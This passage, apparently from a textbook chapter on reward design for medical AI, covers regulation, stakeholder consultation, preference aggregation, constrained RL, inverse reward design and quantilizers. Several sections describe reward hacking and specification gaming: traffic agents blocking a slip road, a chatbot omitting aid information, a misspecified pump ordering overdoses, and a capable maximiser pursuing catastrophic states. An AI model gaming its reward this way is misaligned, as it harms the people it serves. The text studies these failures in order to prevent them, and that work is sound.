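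The exercise prompts might not count as a medical device if the company sells them as general fitness advice. Dose advice would be at least class IIa and could well be higher. A pump that measures blood sugar and sets the dose itself would be in class III under another rule, which covers such closed-loop systems.

These rules may soon change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed putting more software in lower risk classes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that most apps that help patients manage their own condition are now in class IIa, but the proposal would allow them in class I, which needs no outside assessment. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December, so the proposal is not yet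 law.

COCIR, a trade association, complains in its position paper *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that key words in the proposed rule, including "inform" and "drive", are too open to interpretation. Those words would matter a lot for the health app, because a suggested dose informs Ruth's decision if she checks it but in practice drives her treatment if she accepts it every time. The designer may not know which is happening until patients have used the app for months.

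A lower class could also remove a system from the AI Act's high-risk category, since a product that needs no outside assessment fails the second condition. The proposal would also change how the Act covers medical devices. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned against taking them out of the Act. Its members earn money from assessments, so it has an interest in the outcome, but a lower class could still remove both the outside assessment and the Act's high-risk requirements.

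### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who build controls for chemical plants, railways and machines separately grade each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. The international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels. For a function that rarely has to act, level 1 allows between one failure in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

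The level depends on how much the function has to reduce the risk. Suppose the pump's controller would order a dangerous overdose once in every 10 patient-years, and society would tolerate one in every 50,000. A separate cut-off then has to reduce the rate by a factor of 5,000, so it can fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which puts it in level 3.

The result depends on an accurate estimate of how often the controller will misbehave. If a misspecified reward makes the controller order an overdose every month, the cut-off has to act 120 times as often as planned, and an overdose gets through about once in 417 patient-years, even though the cut-off is as reliable as before. If engineers overlook a hazard entirely, there is no protective function to grade.

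| System of grades | What it grades | Basis for the grade | Likely source of misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An AI system in a particular use | Listed uses, or a role in product safety | The company describes the purpose too narrowly, or doesn't treat a bad objective as a failure |
| Medical device classes | A whole device or piece of software | Intended purpose and possible harm to patients | Advice turns into control because patients stop checking it |
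| Safety integrity levels | One safety function | How much the function must reduce a risk | Engineers miss a hazard or underestimate how often it will arise |

None of these systems grades the assumptions inside a reward function. The same class IIa app might contain a harmless assumption about when Ruth likes to walk and a dangerous one about whether she reads the dose before accepting it. Designers should therefore treat the legal class as the minimum level of caution, set a threshold for each assumption, and reassess the assumptions and thresholds whenever the app gains a new power.

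## Consulting the people affected

A designer who works alone has to guess what other people would accept, but the team behind the health app could ask them. The team would have to find out who the app affects, determine which questions those people get to decide, choose how to ask them, combine their answers, and tell them what changed.

### Finding the people and deciding what they may settle

Designers often distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect ones, who live with its effects. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) mentions the complaint that including both makes a project unmanageably large. The team can keep the list of stakeholders manageable by asking, for each of the app's actions, who receives it, who has to respond to it, and who would suffer if it were wrong. A night alarm reaches Ruth, wakes her grandson and may bring a call to the nurse on duty.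 Patients without smartphones don't use the app, but they wait longer if nurses spend their time on people who do. The team should begin with the people who could suffer most and are least able to opt out.

Some of the people affected will refuse to take part. *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that abstaining can be a form of participation, so the team should record refusals and the reasons for them.

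The people consulted might decide the aims, reward terms, weights or limits, or whether to build the system at all. Patients know which nights they would give up for better readings, so they are well placed to judge aims and weights. Clinicians and statisticians should help judge whether a term measures its aim, because that is partly a technical question. Setting a limit, such as a maximum dose, requires both kinds of knowledge.

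*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) collects 131 projects that involve the public in AI. To qualify, a project had to document some way for people to influence decisions, so user testing alone did not count. Participation was most common when projects formulated the problem, evaluated the system or governed it, and less common during model development and training. In reinforcement learning, designers usually set the reward weights during development and training.

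The question of whether to build a system stays open only briefly. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania launched a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the official record and calls the case "foreclosure at procurement". The county called community engagement a priority and held six meetings about the project. But the official documents never mention a concern that researchers documented with affected families in 2019, not even as one the county rejected. This may be partly because the research appeared three years after the launch. Even so, a county that consulted families should be able to show what the families asked for and what it did in response.

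### Can people without training write a reward?

Designers often assume that ordinary people can state a goal but not a reward function. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with 15 people who each watched videos of three simple tasks: a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each task, participants wrote a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and a reward function (a table of points for taking certain actions when certain facts were true). A goal or reward function counted as correct if it would lead a system to behave as in the video.

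| Version of the test | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also show which facts stop being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with points for facts and not for actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Goals scored low in the main study mostly because people listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it had put down by the end. When the videos made this clearer, the gap between goals and rewards almost disappeared. Another 15 people read a finished specification and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93 per cent of the time for goals and 91 per cent for rewards.

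Most participants still preferred goals. Writing a reward took about 80 per cent longer, and they rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4 for a goal. Rani and colleagues call their results preliminary because the tasks were tiny and nothing in them happened by chance. The video also showed participants what they wanted, so they didn't have to decide for themselves. The study therefore supports letting patients read and criticise a reward more than letting them write one, especially as more than half of the rewards in the main study were wrong.

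### Asking people to explain themselves

Another approach is to let people describe what they want and help them think it through. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a chat system that does this. In their main study, 21 people watched clips of an agent picking apples on a small grid that it shared with three neighbours, and said whether it was behaving respectfully and why. A language model then guessed which features of the behaviour mattered to each person and suggested others to consider, all of which the person could accept, reject or rethink. The system then asked about the clip for which its prediction was least certain, and used the whole conversation to predict how that person would judge new clips.

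The system matched people's own judgements 68 per cent of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50. Without the reflective exchange, it scored 59. A conventional model trained on 30 labelled clips from one person also scored 59. A model trained on everyone's clips together had 21 times as much data but scored 48, no better than guessing.

The pooled model did badly because people meant different things by respect. The earlier version of the study, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), lists twelve features they used, such as staying in one's own orchard, picking up other people's rubbish, and entering a neighbour's orchard only if the neighbour had done so first. One person used a single feature and three people used seven. Only two people used the same set.

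In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Reflection again raised accuracy, from 53 to 65 per cent. But these participants agreed with one another more than those in the first study did, and a pooled model trained on 30 answers from each of them reached 77 per cent. A designer should therefore measure how much people agree before deciding whether to pool their answers.

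All 30 participants came from one university, and the language models that Blair and colleagues used are now old. Several participants said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. This may have been real reflection, but a company could also use suggestions to lead patients towards the answers it wants, and better models won't remove that problem. The team should keep a record of what each patient said before seeing any suggestions.

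### How pooled comparisons can outvote a large loss

After collecting the answers, the designer has to combine them. Suppose the app also schedules a clinic's nurses for 100 patients. Moving the nurses from nights to days would give 60 patients quicker answers, a gain of 1 point each, but the other 40, who have low blood sugar at night, would lose 5 points each. The total change is 60 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −140. If every patient compares the two rotas, 60 per cent choose the day rota. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their answers scores the day rota higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and a system trained on those scores would move the nurses.

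More comparisons would not help, because the answers don't show how much each patient would gain or lose. If the 40 patients stood to lose only 0.1 points each, everyone would give the same answers as before, but the day rota would bring a total gain of 60 − 4 = 56. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when answers depend on something missing from the algorithm's data, such as who is answering, no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons alone. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who need the money.

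Siththaranjan and colleagues also work out what the algorithm computes in such cases. If it sees unlimited comparisons and every pair of options comes up equally often, it ranks the options by their Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank all the candidates, and each candidate gets more points the higher a voter places it. This gives the same order as each option's average share of wins against the others:

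$$B(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

where $n$ is the number of options and $P(a\succ b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$.

A Borda count doesn't always follow the majority. Suppose the clinic wants to hold a weekly class and asks the 100 patients about three places. Sixty of them rank the town hall first, the school second and the library third. The other 40 rank the school first, the library second and the town hall last. The town hall beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its average share is 0.6. The school gets 0.4 against the town hall and 1 against the library, so it wins with an average of 0.7.

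The school may well be the better choice, since nobody puts it last. But the town hall would win if the library, which is nobody's favourite, were not on the list. A designer can therefore change the outcome by choosing which options to show, perhaps without realising it. Patients can also change it by lying. If the 60 who want the town hall falsely rank the library above the school, the school's average drops to 0.4 and the town hall wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the usual training methods for chatbots inherit Borda's tendency to pass over an option that beats every other option head to head.

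Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches average welfare if people's disagreements are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The nurses' rota doesn't meet this condition because one option matters far more to 40 patients than any option does to the rest.

### Other ways to combine answers

Suppose the clinic also considers a mixed rota, which gives each of the 60 patients half a point and takes half a point from each of the 40. The best rota depends on the rule for combining interests.

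| Rule | Choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in each comparison | Day rota | It beats both others by 60 to 40 |
| Borda count | Day rota | Its average share is 0.6, against 0.5 for the mixed rota and 0.4 for the night rota |
| Highest total welfare | Mixed rota | The total change is +10, against 0 for the night rota and −140 for the day rota |
| Veto for anyone who would lose more than 1 point, then majority | Mixed rota | Forty patients veto the day rota, and the mixed rota then wins by 60 to 40 |
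| Smallest loss for the person who loses most | Night rota | Nobody loses anything |

The last rule blocks any change that hurts anyone, even slightly, because it measures losses from the present arrangement. If the present arrangement is unfair, it is better to compare how well off the worst-off patients would be under each rota. A veto is easier to defend when it protects a need, as in this case, than when it protects a strong want. Adding up welfare requires measuring how much each person gains or loses, and patients who know how the clinic will use their answers may exaggerate. Records of night-time emergencies would be harder to inflate than points on a questionnaire.

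When people don't have to share a decision, the designer can avoid the conflict by learning a separate reward for each person. Each patient can have her own alarm settings, for example, but all the patients share the same nurses. Separate rewards also help with shared decisions, because the designer can see who would lose and then openly choose a rule for combining them. Blair and colleagues mention one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, which learns several reward models and combines them with an egalitarian rule so that the majority does not dominate.

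If nobody recorded who gave which answer, the designer can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, where some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. When they mixed the two kinds of comparison without labels, the method correctly detected that something hidden was affecting the raters' judgments.

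The cautious version of the new method judges each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that please one group of raters and alarm the other. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25 per cent of cases, and the cautious version did so in 13 per cent. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The clinic could use the method to detect that patients disagree about the rota, but not to find out whether the 40 would lose 5 points or 0.1.

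### Distributing donated food

The most complete example comes from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to charities. Its staff chose a charity for each donation by hand, and 20 per cent of the charities received 70 per cent of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping 23 participants, including staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the charities, design a matching algorithm. The algorithm scored possible matches, so its designers had to choose terms and weights as they would for a reward function, although it did not use reinforcement learning.

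Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. A program used these answers to learn how much weight each person gave each factor. Fifteen people also wrote their own scoring rules and then chose the model that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model. One of the other five kept his own rules because he thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions, even though his rules predicted only 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 per cent.

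The way people were asked also affected what they said. When a staff member compared realistic cases, she focused on travel time, but when she wrote rules, she gave more weight to poverty and income. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more practical. A designer who used only one of these methods would have learned only part of her view.

For each donation, each person's model ranked the charities, and a Borda count combined the rankings. All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the staff, 24 to the charities, 19 to the volunteers and 11 to the donors. There were three staff members and eight people from charities, so each staff member had about five times the influence of each person from a charity.

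The team then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Inequality between charities fell from 68 to 42, on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 100 (one charity gets everything). The half of the charities that received least went from about 5 per cent of donations to about 20. Staff had feared that a fairer distribution would mean more driving, but the typical trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are strong, but they come from a simulation, in which no volunteer could turn down a trip. In the planned system, a staff member would still make the final choice from the algorithm's top twelve.

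The people who eat the food did not take part. *WeBuildAI* explains that they usually don't know where it comes from, that the nonprofit had no contact details for them, and that charity staff spoke on their behalf. Even if they don't know about delivery routes, they know whether a carload of bread is useful to them.

### Public input on chatbots

Companies have tried consultation on a larger scale. In Collective Constitutional AI (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers kept statements supported across groups with different opinions and turned them into a list of principles, called a constitution. They then trained one model on this constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two constitutions overlapped by about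 half. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

This case is unusual because the organisers trained a model on the public's answers and measured the difference. But choosing statements with broad support leaves out the questions that divide people, which the company still has to answer.

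OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries that compared their views with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the ranking. A language model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

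OpenAI adopted some of the changes to the Model Spec that these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It acknowledges that it chose the prompts, that participants had to read English, and that it did not ask them whether the final changes reflected their views. The 80 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI did not report how far these changes affected the behaviour of a model.

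### Who gets a phone call

ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, runs a mobile health programme for mothers. Its health workers can make only so many calls each week to keep mothers engaged, so someone has to decide which mothers to call. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to turn a planner's stated priority into a reward function for these decisions. A typical instruction was to focus on young mothers and those with low incomes.

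Such instructions leave a lot open. The planner has not said how young is young, or whether a poor mother of 35 should come before a richer one of 20. When another language model judges which of two rewards fits the instruction better, its answer is therefore uncertain. Kim and colleagues allow for this by treating the judged probability $q$ that one reward is better as a range:

$$q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

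where the designer chooses $\rho$ to set the amount of caution. Training then assumes whichever end of the range is worse for the model's current opinion. With $\rho=0.04$, a probability of 60 per cent becomes a range from about 50 to 70, so the model learns little from it. A probability of 95 per cent becomes a range from about 91 to 99, which is still a clear preference. In a simulation based on the ARMMAN programme, the method coped better with unreliable judgements than the standard one.

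The method makes the system interpret the planner's instruction more carefully, but it doesn't check whether the planner's priority is right. Older mothers would get fewer calls under this priority, which they had no part in choosing. Before using such a reward, the programme could present two or three versions of the instruction to a group of mothers and explain who would get more or fewer calls under each.

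### Criticisms of consultation

The most common criticism is that consultation changes nothing. Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* warns that organisations may ignore what the public says, or use it to justify bad outcomes. *The Right to AI* (2025) adds that people tire of repeated consultations that produce no results. An organisation can reduce this risk by announcing in advance which decisions are open to change, and afterwards publishing what people asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest. If no decisions are open to change, it should call the exercise research, not participation.

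Reporting back can also correct the organisation's assumptions. Staff at 412 Food Rescue had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips. When they saw the volunteers' models, they learned that some volunteers gave the charities' needs just as much weight. But openness can reduce trust, as it did for one volunteer who saw how little weight the nonprofit's staff gave to poverty and access to food.

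Critics also object that companies get valuable work for little or nothing. *WeBuildAI* paid $10 an hour for sessions spread over a year, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. Rani and colleagues paid $18.50 an hour for an online survey. Fair pay, childcare and evening sessions partly answer the objection. But a patient who is paid to approve a finished design has still not been consulted in any useful sense, because they had no influence over it.

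Panels are often unrepresentative. All but one of the *WeBuildAI* participants were white, and the average household income of those who reported it was $65,700. The researchers relied on people who answered an email. A random sample would be fairer but could still miss a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose 2 per cent of patients get no warning symptoms before a severe low. A random panel of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them ($0.98^{50}$). The team should recruit such patients deliberately, without assuming that their share of the panel matches their share of all patients.

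At least for small tasks, the results of Rani and colleagues weaken some engineers' doubt that ordinary people know enough to help. Trained designers also make plenty of mistakes with rewards. Patients can say whether they would accept one more severe low a year in return for fewer alarms, provided that the team explains what a severe low is like and what the alternatives are. They shouldn't have to judge whether an algorithm will converge. Their stated preferences still need interpretation, because people may have adapted them to having few options.

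Designers remain responsible for what they build even after consulting the people affected. If a panel of patients approves a dangerous dose, the designer must still refuse to build a system that would give it.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Because consultation is slow and expensive, designers have begun to simulate it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, had a language model play the stakeholder. Simulation is a cheap way to draft a list of concerns, find confusing questions and choose which trade-offs to ask real people about. By having a model play Ruth's grandson, the team might remember that alarms wake other people.

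A model's simulation is much weaker evidence about what the real grandson wants. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion poll questions with Americans' answers. The models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, and asking a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove the mismatch. Current models are far more capable, but a simulated patient's answers still draw only on what someone has written down. They cannot reveal that the alarm is inaudible from the kitchen, or that Ruth stopped using the app because its voice reminds her of the hospital.

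OpenAI's survey shows how a model can miss what people mean even when it has their answers. In one conversation, a researcher who read participants' explanations inferred that they would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated process missed this. Members of a simulated panel also tend to share errors, so agreement among a thousand simulated patients from one model is closer to one opinion than to a thousand.

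How accurate a simulation must be depends on how much confidence the decision requires. Suppose a model predicts patients' views correctly 68 per cent of the time, as the reflective system did for respect. With the harms and benefits assumed earlier, that would be enough for timing exercise prompts, where the threshold was 50 per cent, but not for medicine reminders, where it was 90 per cent. For dose advice, the team could use simulated patients to prepare questions, but it should then ask real patients, including those who often miss warnings.

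Even a perfect prediction of Ruth's opinion would not be enough for the insulin pump, because her consent also matters. A model may correctly predict that she would accept the pump's balance of risks, but she has not accepted it until someone has explained it to her and she has agreed.

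## Limiting what the system may do when the reward is in doubt

Even after testing a reward and consulting patients, a designer may lack the confidence that the stakes require. The designer can then reduce the damage from a wrong assumption, for example by giving the system less to do, setting limits that no reward can outweigh, treating the written reward as a clue to what people want, keeping the system close to behaviour people already accept, or having it ask for help.

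### Giving the system less to do

A system can't take an action that its designer has removed, however highly the reward function would score it. The designer therefore needs to know which actions could do serious harm, but not exactly how the reward is wrong. The health app's team could restrict the insulin pump's actions in four ways.

| What the team narrows | Restriction | What patients lose |
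|---|---|---|
| Actions | The pump may move the background dose at most 20 per cent from the level the doctor set | Help when their needs change quickly, as in an infection |
| Users | Only adults who still feel the warning symptoms of low blood sugar | Patients who miss the warnings, and might benefit most, have to wait |
| Places | Only homes where someone else can respond to an alarm | People who live alone go without |
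| Decisions | The pump adjusts doses overnight, and Ruth chooses her mealtime doses | Ruth still has to do the calculations, and sometimes gets them wrong |

The effect of a limit depends on what the change is measured from. If the team allowed a change of 20 per cent from the previous day's dose instead of from the doctor's level, the dose could double in four days. A limit on single decisions can also miss harm that builds up. Zhao (2026) notes in the review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a system for allocating care may pose little risk to anyone in each decision but still create inequality by repeatedly turning the same people away.

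Leaving the other decisions to a person works only if that person actually considers them. Clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so what patients receive depends on both the software and the clinician. Zhao warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. For example, a nurse who has approved hundreds of sensible doses may approve a dangerous one without reading it. Zhao recommends recording how the system presents its advice, how people can override it and how long they take to respond.

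A theoretical argument also supports limiting a system's abilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* compares a robot that has an untrained controller with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function. The first will probably fall over and lie there. The second would do all it could to reach high-scoring states, which may look nothing like the world we know. Under the paper's conditions, making a very capable system safe would take an impractical amount of information about people's preferences, but limiting its capability by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The model is abstract and concerns systems far more capable than an insulin pump, so the team can't use it to decide how much to limit their own system.

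### Replacing penalties with limits

Designers usually discourage a bad outcome by giving it a large negative reward. The alternative is to count bad outcomes separately, as costs, and limit them:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_{t+1}\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_{t+1}\right]\le d$$

Here $c_{t+1}$ is the cost at each step, such as 1 for a severe low and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the highest expected total cost the designer will tolerate.

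Suppose the pump's reward instead subtracts 10,000 points for a severe low. A tighter blood sugar target would earn 2 extra points a day but add a 1 in 1,000 daily risk of a severe low. The expected penalty from that risk is 10 points a day, so the pump keeps the old target. But if someone later adds a bonus for steady readings, worth 15 points a day under the tighter target, the pump will switch and cause an extra severe low about every three years. A limit of one severe low in 10,000 days would rule out the tighter target whatever bonuses anyone added. Zhao gives the same reason for not expressing strict medical exclusions only as large penalties.

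Many algorithms solve the constrained problem by turning the limit back into a penalty and adjusting its size during training. They maximise

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_c(\pi)-d\right)$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ the expected cost, and $\lambda$ a penalty that rises while the cost is above $d$ and falls while it is below. The designer chooses a tolerable risk, which patients and doctors can discuss, and the algorithm finds the penalty that achieves it.

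A limit on average harm still permits rare disasters. Suppose the limit is an average of 30 seconds a night with dangerously low blood sugar. A pump could meet it with 30 seconds every night, which would do Ruth little harm, or with more than eight hours on one night in 1,000 and none on the rest, which could kill her. Averaging over patients creates a similar problem. If 9,900 patients have no severe lows and the other 100 have ten a year each, the average is one per patient every ten years.

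The team could set a separate limit for each patient and restrict the chance of any long low as well as the average time spent low. For rare but severe harms, Zhao suggests blocking particular actions by rule and giving clinicians the authority to intervene. One such rule is a maximum dose, which a separate component can enforce without using the reward. These rules also help because a reward can't express some attitudes to risk, such as Ruth's refusal to accept any chance of a coma. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that rewards have this limitation even for agents that keep track of the rewards they have already collected.

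Limits can be wrong too. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. For example, a maximum of 10 units per dose doesn't prevent two 9-unit doses an hour apart. An overly strict limit is also dangerous, because a pump that avoids every low by withholding insulin will make Ruth seriously ill.

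Learning to respect an unknown limit is harder still. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) discusses two methods that guarantee a system will do so. Both assume that the system starts with a policy known to be safe, that it can observe the safety costs, and that someone periodically resets it. A simulator can meet all three conditions, but a system that treats patients can't meet the third, because nobody can return a patient to an earlier state.

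### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, and the reward may be meaningless in others. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a system should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that took it literally might drive into the lava.

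The method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment she was thinking of. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote, $w$ a possible set of true weights, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ describe the behaviour that her reward produces there, such as the average number of steps and squares of grass. The probability that $w$ is what she really wants is then

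$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{e^{\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The prior $P(w)$ is how plausible $w$ was before Alice wrote anything. The product $w^{\top}\tilde\phi$ is how good the resulting behaviour would be if $w$ were correct. $\beta$ is how skilled the system assumes she is. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so the fraction measures how well her choice compares with the alternatives.

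Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards. Reward A leads to a path of 8 steps with no grass, and reward B to a path of 6 steps, 4 of them on grass. She writes A. If her true reward is −1 per step and another −1 per square of grass, the paths are worth −8 and −10. If she doesn't mind grass, they are worth −8 and −6. With $\beta=1$, she would choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88 per cent, in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. If the robot considered both cases equally likely beforehand, it should now be 88 per cent sure that she minds grass.

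Neither path crosses lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the comparison. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore don't change, even if Alice gave lava a weight of zero. Similarly, if the pump's team had only ordinary days in mind, their reward is no evidence about what the pump should do when Ruth can't keep food down.

Uncertainty about the reward makes no difference if the robot then maximises the average. If lava could be worth anything from −10 to 10, with an average of 0, the robot will treat it as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample several possible sets of weights $w_i$ and choose the trajectory $\xi$ that does best under the least favourable one:

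$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_i\;w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ describes the trajectory. They also tried taking the worst case separately at each step, which worked better, because one sample no longer had to contain the worst weight for every type of terrain at once.

Worst-case planning needs a point of comparison, since rewards have no natural zero. A robot that compares every plan with its starting position tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. This is sensible near lava but dangerous for an insulin pump if it means delivering no insulin. In the experiments, comparing plans with typical behaviour from training worked best. The equivalent for Ruth would be her doctor's usual plan.

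The experiments used small training maps that were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and small test maps that also had 5 per cent lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. Robots using the new method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings in training but conflicting ones in the test, because the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as one of the familiar terrains, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The researchers generated the faulty rewards themselves, so the results don't show how well the method handles the mistakes that real designers make.

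The method fails if the prior is too narrow to contain the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its colour values, where probably no weighted sum of those values would match what Alice wants. Similarly, if the pump's possible rewards depend only on blood sugar and Ruth's sleep, none of them includes her grandson's sleep. A loud alarm may then score best under all of them, and planning for the worst of them would give no protection. The method can also go wrong if its model of how people choose is wrong, since it assumes that designers' errors follow a simple random pattern.

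*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) later extended the idea to other evidence. It uses the same kind of formula to treat written rewards, comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and use of the off switch as choices between possible behaviours. If Ruth switches the pump off, it should infer that she preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. But the system has to guess what her options were, and the paper warns that a wrong guess can make the reward estimate worse. If she only switched it off to have a shower, the pump would wrongly infer that she objected to what it was about to do.

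*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how caution can change an agent's decision. The agent can take a short cut across one square of unknown value or go round it. The short cut has an average reward of 8.0, and the way round has 5.2. When the agent subtracts two standard deviations to allow for uncertainty, the short cut is worth 2.7 and the agent goes round. If the short cut's value falls steadily with each standard deviation subtracted, the agent would switch at just over one. Somebody has to choose how many to subtract, and the right choice depends on whether the worst the unknown square could contain is a puddle or a cliff.

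### Staying close to behaviour that people accept

A system can also optimise less hard. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by the written reward, and picks one at random from the top few per cent. A quantilizer for insulin could rank the doses doctors give in Ruth's situation and pick one at random from the top tenth.

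If $D(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in the original distribution and $q$ is the fraction that the quantilizer keeps, it will choose $a$ with probability

$$Q_q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

With $q=0.1$, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the original distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large. If doctors give a dangerous dose once in 100,000 decisions, the quantilizer will do so at most once in 10,000, even if the reward ranks that dose first. But if doctors make the error once in 500 decisions, the limit is once in 50, which is too high to be useful.

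MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Repeated decisions are a concern partly because the factor of ten can apply each time. A particular sequence of three doses could become 1,000 times as likely as it was among doctors, so it may be safer to quantilize a plan for the whole day than to quantilize each dose separately.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that quantilization has the best guarantee when the written reward may badly overrate an action but cannot badly underrate one. In the opposite case, either imitating people or fully maximising the reward has a better guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple tasks with deliberately poor rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised this reward fell over. Quantilizers beat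 maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with imitation, the strictest quantilizer did much better on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the same idea to define reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. Reward hacking happens when a system trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, a few automated cars earn reward for the average speed of all vehicles. Higher speeds usually go with shorter journeys, but the automated cars learn to block the slip road, which speeds up traffic on the motorway and leaves the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

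They prove a lower limit on the true improvement. Let $r$ be the correlation, $\Delta$ the improvement in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde\Delta$ the improvement in the proxy, each in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta\ge\frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

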